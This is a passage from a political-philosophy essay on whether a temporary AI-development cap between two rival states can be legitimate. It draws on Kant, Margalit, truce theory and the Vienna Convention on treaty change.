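A leading state could try to break the deadlock by showing restraint before any pact exists. It might postpone a large training run, let foreign experts confirm the delay, and offer to extend it if its rival did the same. Statements of good intentions prove little because any state can easily make them. A delay is stronger evidence because it sacrifices progress, which a state that hopes to dominate would be especially reluctant to do.

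Suppose A is seven months ahead and pauses for six. A loses 2 from the pause if it wants only safety, and 8 if it wants dominance, because it gives up nearly its whole lead. Either way, it gains 5 from a calmer B. Only a state that wants safety would pause, so B can infer A's aim from the pause. With a fourteen-month lead, the same pause would leave A eight months ahead, and even a state that wants dominance might lose only 3. Both kinds of state would then pause, and B would learn nothing about A's aim. As a leader gets further ahead, it has to give up more to be believed, but it also has more to gain from keeping its lead.

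The trailing state has no obligation under this plan and can use the time to catch up, which is one reason leaders resist it. If China depends on following close behind American models, as some analysts think, B would gain less from a pause than A's leaders fear. The pause will also not reassure B if B cannot tell whether A has really stopped or has only stopped publishing.

Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and assurance. Under this approach, A and B could keep competing in commerce and science, but each would give up the projects that most threatened the other's survival and help the other see that it had done so. For example, each might promise not to develop AI for disabling the other's nuclear forces. They could then add incident warnings, contacts between laboratories and regular meetings of officials. These measures would be easier to agree on than a general halt because neither side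 would have to give up most of what it wants from AI.

It also comes closest to what the two governments have begun to do, and it fits the lesson of the 1972 naval agreement that rules against shared dangers can outlast a change in strength. The trailing state stays in because the leader has left its deterrent alone, and the leader stays in because frightening a nuclear power is dangerous however far ahead one is. Both reasons still hold if the gap doubles, provided B's nuclear forces survive. They would no longer hold if a general-purpose AI system could find a way around B's defences, even if nobody had set out to build one that could. An inspector looking for a forbidden military project could find nothing wrong, since the same system might also design medicines and write accounting software.

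A state that wants to stay on top also has difficulty reassuring its rivals. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. In the same discussion he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. Colby may have been sincere, and the two aims are compatible if one side is content to remain somewhat weaker. But a Chinese official who had read the new chip rules a fortnight earlier would want to know how large an advantage the United States meant to keep.

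## Whether an agreement expected to end can be legitimate

Suppose that no design can make the pact between A and B last, and that both governments expect it to fail within five years. Each might then ask why it should comply in the meantime. If the pact is legitimate in the normative sense, A and B are obliged to comply while it lasts, even when they would gain from violating it. Otherwise, they are free to comply only when it suits them.

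Expecting an agreement to end doesn't obviously cancel the obligation to keep it until then, since a tenant with a six-month lease owes rent for all six months. But landlords and tenants don't usually expect to become enemies when the lease ends. Some philosophers think an agreement between rivals who intend to resume their conflict is defective from the start.

### Kant and Margalit on truces

In *On Perpetual Peace*, first published in 1795, the philosopher Immanuel Kant (2012) proposed rules for ending war altogether. Under the first rule, a peace treaty is invalid if a party signs it while secretly reserving some matter for a future war. Kant was thinking of rulers who are too exhausted to keep fighting but intend to revive their old claims at the first good opportunity. He called such a treaty "merely a truce". He would have let states abolish their standing armies gradually, but he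 wanted this rule to apply at once.

Kant objected above all to the secrecy. In an appendix he proposes a test: a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it by making everyone resist. One of his examples is a ruler who promises to help another state and later claims that, as a mere official of his own state, he has no duty to keep the promise. If he announced this beforehand, other states would avoid him or unite against him. Kant also applies the test to weak states that plan to attack a neighbour merely because it has grown powerful. If they declared their plan, the neighbour would strike first. By this test, A's fear that B will overtake it does not justify sabotage.

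Passing the test doesn't make a policy just. Kant points out that a ruler with decisive power need not hide his plans. If B could no longer resist, A could announce that it would abandon the cap the next day, and the announcement would not help B.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) holds that a truce ends violence, while peace also ends the expectation of it. One of his examples is the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. In March 1918 Lenin's government gave up large parts of Russia to Germany to save the revolution, which the Bolsheviks justified as a tactical retreat. They annulled the treaty that November, two days after Germany signed an armistice with the Allies.

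Margalit also discusses the pact of Hudaybiyya, which Muhammad made in 628 with the Quraysh, the tribe that controlled Mecca. He tentatively reads it as a truce that Muhammad was not really committed to keeping if circumstances changed, and says that Judaism and Christianity offer parallels. According to Muslim tradition, the Quraysh broke the pact first by helping to attack one of Muhammad's allies. When a truce ends early, each side can usually accuse the other of a violation.

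Margalit thinks a promise of permanent peace has a special force that a truce lacks. He imagines an aggressor that has seized two provinces from its neighbour. The aggressor offers to return one, whose inhabitants it has been oppressing, if the neighbour gives up its claim to the other for good. The offer is unjust, because both provinces belong to the neighbour. But Margalit holds that if the neighbour accepts, it and its later generations must keep the promise, because people have an immense stake in peace agreements being more than ceasefires.

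If A and B describe their pact as temporary, they can claim only the force of an ordinary promise for it, not this special force. But they also ask less of each other. B might agree to stay seven months behind in AI for five years even if it would refuse to accept second place forever.

A short term doesn't make every agreement legitimate. Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it helps to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, and he would accept one only to prevent much worse cruelty. He argues that the people who made the bargain protecting the import of slaves until 1808 in the US Constitution needed a realistic prospect of ending slavery within a generation. His test concerns how long the cruelty lasts, which may be much longer than the agreement. If A gave B surveillance systems for its prison camps in exchange for the cap, the pact would be rotten even if it expired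 in a year, because the camps would remain.

Rawls's demand for stability for the right reasons doesn't rule out every pact that its parties expect to outgrow, because how long a commitment lasts is a separate matter from why someone keeps it. A government could decide on principle to honour a five-year promise to the last day, even if it would gain by breaking it in the third year, and its rival could then rely on it for five years. The Rawlsian objection applies to a government that would leave early whenever it gained by leaving, but not to one that openly agreed to a short term and means to keep it.

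### The case for a temporary pact

In *Instability and modus vivendi* (2021), Nat Rutherford concedes that a modus vivendi is unstable in order to answer two charges he considers more serious, that it makes injustice permanent and that it protects the status quo. He argues that a theory that accepts instability is no more likely than liberal theory to entrench injustice, and that it leaves room for radical political action that mainstream liberal theory rules out. If nobody regards the terms as final, people who suffer under them can keep trying to change them.

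Rutherford accepts unstable arrangements only under certain conditions. Fumagalli (2022), in *Modus Vivendi Arrangements, Stability, and the All-Subjected Principle*, reports that for Rutherford the parties must find an arrangement more acceptable than the available alternatives for containing violence. Like Horton, Rutherford also excludes domination by force. These conditions don't include permanence. *Moral Pluralism and Political Disagreement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, makes legitimacy depend on peace and acceptance, and doesn't require permanence either.

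This defence suits B if B is rising. A permanent cap might keep it in second place, while a temporary one lets it seek better terms later. But instability helps whichever side has gained bargaining power, and that may be the side that already had the better deal. If A's lead has doubled by the time the terms are revised, A will largely set the new ones. Instability therefore lets the victim of an unjust agreement challenge it only if the victim has grown stronger or has a right to reopen the terms regardless of its strength.

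Other philosophers defend truces more directly. In *Truces*, Nir Eisikovits studies what he calls truce thinking, the outlook of people who try to manage and reduce a conflict without ending it for good. According to *Political reconciliation, the rule of law, and truces*, he argues that most conflicts now wind down piecemeal, as the two sides agree on narrow questions. *Jus Interruptus Bellum* (2017) finds it plausible that people should stop thinking only in terms of all-out war and lasting peace, and recognise conditions in between. A and B's exchange of incident warnings would be an agreement on a narrow question, worth having even if their rivalry never ended.

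*Truce thinking and just war theory* (2017) agrees that truces deserve attention but argues that Eisikovits needs the principles of just war theory, the tradition concerned with when and how states may fight. The objection has some force, because a pause can save lives or give an aggressor time to prepare a worse war, and the fact that fighting has stopped doesn't show which is happening.

Many people distrust truces for that reason. The National Interest's *Truces versus Permanent Peace* (2013) noted that many Israelis saw a recent truce with Hamas as a chance for Hamas to rest and rearm, even though a leading cleric in Gaza had declared violating it a sin. Open war resumed in July 2014. The 1953 Korean armistice, however, has held off a return to full-scale war for more than seventy years without a peace treaty.

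Rivals can also set a quarrel aside openly. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. None of them gave up its claim in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but nothing they do while the treaty is in force can strengthen those claims. Reserving a matter for the future resembles the practice Kant condemned, except that these countries did it openly, in the treaty's text. They have kept the continent free of military bases since 1961.

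A temporary pact is also easier to justify when it postpones a grave danger. Suppose that an AI race between A and B carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. A pact reduces the risk to 1 per cent a year for five years, and then the race resumes. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe falls from about 40 per cent to about 26 per cent. If researchers use the five years to cut the later race's risk to 3 per cent a year, the ten-year figure falls to about 18 per cent.

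These benefits give both governments a moral reason to comply, because a violation would endanger people in both countries and elsewhere. That reason holds even if the pact doesn't last beyond the fifth year, as long as the pact actually reduces the danger, though the terms may still be unfair to one side.

### Promises made at an earlier balance of power

Under an old doctrine of international law, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), a fundamental change in the conditions behind a treaty could release a state from its promise. Governments were tempted to use this argument when they grew stronger. After losing the Crimean War, Russia agreed in 1856 to keep no war fleet in the Black Sea. In 1870, while France, one of the victors, was losing a war against Prussia and its German allies, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound. The European powers met in London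 and declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent, but they also agreed to end the restriction on Russia's fleet.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties keeps the doctrine but restricts it severely. A state may invoke a change of circumstances only if all of the following are true:

- The change is fundamental, and the parties did not foresee it.
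- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

A state can't use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or rely on a change it caused by its own breach.

Judges have read these conditions narrowly. In the 1973 fisheries case, Iceland also argued that heavier fishing around its coasts had changed the circumstances of its agreement with Britain. The International Court of Justice answered that a change must make the obligation essentially different from what the state had promised. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge.

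The argument occasionally works. In 1998 the European Court of Justice refused to overturn the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had broken apart in a war. Yugoslavia's breakup was a much more drastic change than a shift in two governments' relative strength.

If A pulled ahead and wanted to drop the cap, Article 62 would probably not help it. A could plausibly argue that rough equality with B was an essential basis of its consent. But its obligation to keep training runs below a fixed size would not have changed, even though compliance now meant giving up more. A had also foreseen the shift, and the more clearly two governments expect their relative strength to change, the less either can use that change as a legal excuse.

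The law therefore presumes that a promise still binds after the balance of power changes. A treaty can still set an end date or give the parties a right to withdraw. If the text is silent, Article 56 of the Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and a party that may leave must normally give twelve months' notice. A and B would do better to discuss how their pact will end before they sign it than to look for an excuse to leave afterwards.

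### Three versions of the pact

Suppose first that A and B agree to a five-year cap. Talks on renewal begin after three years, and if they fail, both sides raise the cap in steps during a sixth year. Kant might call this a truce, but A and B haven't presented it as anything else, and neither has hidden how long it intends to be bound. Each could publish its plan to comply for the agreed term and then decide again, and the other would still take part.

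The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. Several countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them permanently, so the 1968 treaty called for a conference 25 years after it took effect to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A known final year makes cheating more tempting, as in the repeated game. That is a reason to inspect more closely towards the end, but it doesn't release anyone from the promise.

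Suppose A and B sign a pact with no end date, though each privately expects it to collapse within three years. Whether they have acted in bad faith depends on what they intend. A couple can know that many marriages fail and still sincerely intend to stay together. If A intends to comply for as long as B does, and would be glad to find its forecast wrong, it has made no secret reservation for a future conflict. But if A expects the collapse because it plans to leave as soon as it is strong enough, it has made the reservation that Kant condemned. The same applies to B, and if both plan to leave, the agreement is still dishonest.

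Even if A and B mean well, the open-ended pact has faults that the five-year pact avoids. Because they have agreed on no way to end it, it will probably end in a violation or a quarrel over whether one occurred. Other people may also plan as if it will last. A smaller country might close its own AI programme because it trusts the two powers to restrain each other, while officials in both capitals expect that restraint to fail. A and B would then have misled the smaller country, though not each other, since each can guess what the other thinks.

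The governments might reply that admitting their doubts would bring on the collapse. This is a serious point, because each might start preparing to leave once it heard the other's doubts. But they could protect against a collapse without announcing those doubts, by including a review every two years and a procedure for winding up the cap. Governments routinely include such terms in treaties they hope to keep.

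In the remaining case, B signs to gain time to overtake A. B can do this honestly. It might hope to catch up by training more engineers and finding better methods, while respecting the cap until the pact ends. A presumably expects this of a rival and can do the same. B could even publish its plan, and A might still sign because the pact protects A from an accident while it lasts.

B is being dishonest if it plans to exceed the cap once it has caught up, or is already preparing a secret training run. A would not have signed if B had disclosed this. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state may treat its consent as invalid if another state's fraudulent conduct led it to sign. False declarations about B's data centres could count as fraud, but A would find it very hard to prove what B's leaders secretly intended.

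If A trusts B and turns out to be wrong, A is not to blame in the same way. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, says that Britain's trust in Hitler at Munich was in itself an error of political judgement, and that Britain failed morally by not recognising him as radically evil. A's officials could likewise trust B too much without wronging anybody.

B's leaders might defend the deception by saying that A is a bully. In his story of the two provinces, Margalit considers the view that a victim may accept part of what it is owed and later break its promise to the aggressor. He rejects this view because it would make peace agreements worth no more than ceasefires. Even if the view were right, it would not excuse B if A had used no threats and the terms were reasonably fair. Lenin had a better excuse at Brest-Litovsk because he signed while German troops were advancing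 into Russia.

B's dishonesty would not justify every response from A. If A found evidence of a forbidden training run, it could demand an inspection, suspend its own compliance or leave the agreement. If A knew only that B was catching up, Kant's argument against attacking a powerful neighbour would still apply. Kant ridiculed governments that justify undermining a rival by pointing to its probable dominance.

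Whether a temporary pact is legitimate thus depends largely on openness and good faith, and very little on its length. A five-year pact can bind both sides, but a side may have no obligation to keep even a pact described as permanent if its partner deceived it.

### When no pact would have been better

Even an honest pact can be a bad one. The example of the ten-year risk assumed that the race resumed after five years with the same annual risk as before. But A and B might have spent the end of the cap period preparing for the burst of development that Finke warned about. Suppose the first year after the pact carried a 20 per cent risk and later years carried 5 per cent. The ten-year risk would then be about 38 per cent, barely below the 40 per cent without a pact. If the first year's risk were above about 23 per cent, the two states would have been safer over the ten years without the pact.

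This objection defeats some temporary pacts, because gaining time doesn't justify a pact that makes the danger worse. Horton denies that anyone who values a modus vivendi must seek peace on any terms. But the damage comes from the burst of activity when the pact ends, which A and B can reduce by raising the cap in small steps and limiting the chips that each may accumulate. If they discover halfway through that the pact is increasing the danger, they can also release each other from it by consent, so neither government has to choose between keeping a harmful promise and secretly breaking it.

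A pact that leaves only one side worse off is a harder case. Suppose that without a pact A's lead would have grown from seven months to nine by the fifth year. Under the pact, B dismantles its largest data centres, while A keeps its own running for permitted work. When the cap lifts, A can start large training runs at once, and its lead grows to fourteen months before B has rebuilt. A has kept every term, but B is worse off because it complied. B has a fair complaint, particularly if A foresaw this when it proposed the terms.

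The complaint depends on comparing B's position with where it would have been without a pact. If A's lead would have reached fourteen months anyway, the pact hasn't harmed B, even if B dislikes the result. A and B could reduce the risk of harm by closing similar data centres and by forbidding either side to start a large run until both have had time to rebuild. These terms would have to be settled by the day of signing, because by the fifth year A would have little reason to offer them.

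Other countries can be left worse off too. Fumagalli argues that if realists want a modus vivendi to rest on acceptance by everyone subject to it, they must show that all those people can object and be heard. Suppose A and B persuade smaller countries to close their large data centres, then let the cap expire after a private meeting. The smaller countries would face a renewed race, less able to protect themselves than before. A and B would owe them at least a place in the renewal talks and enough notice to reopen their data centres.
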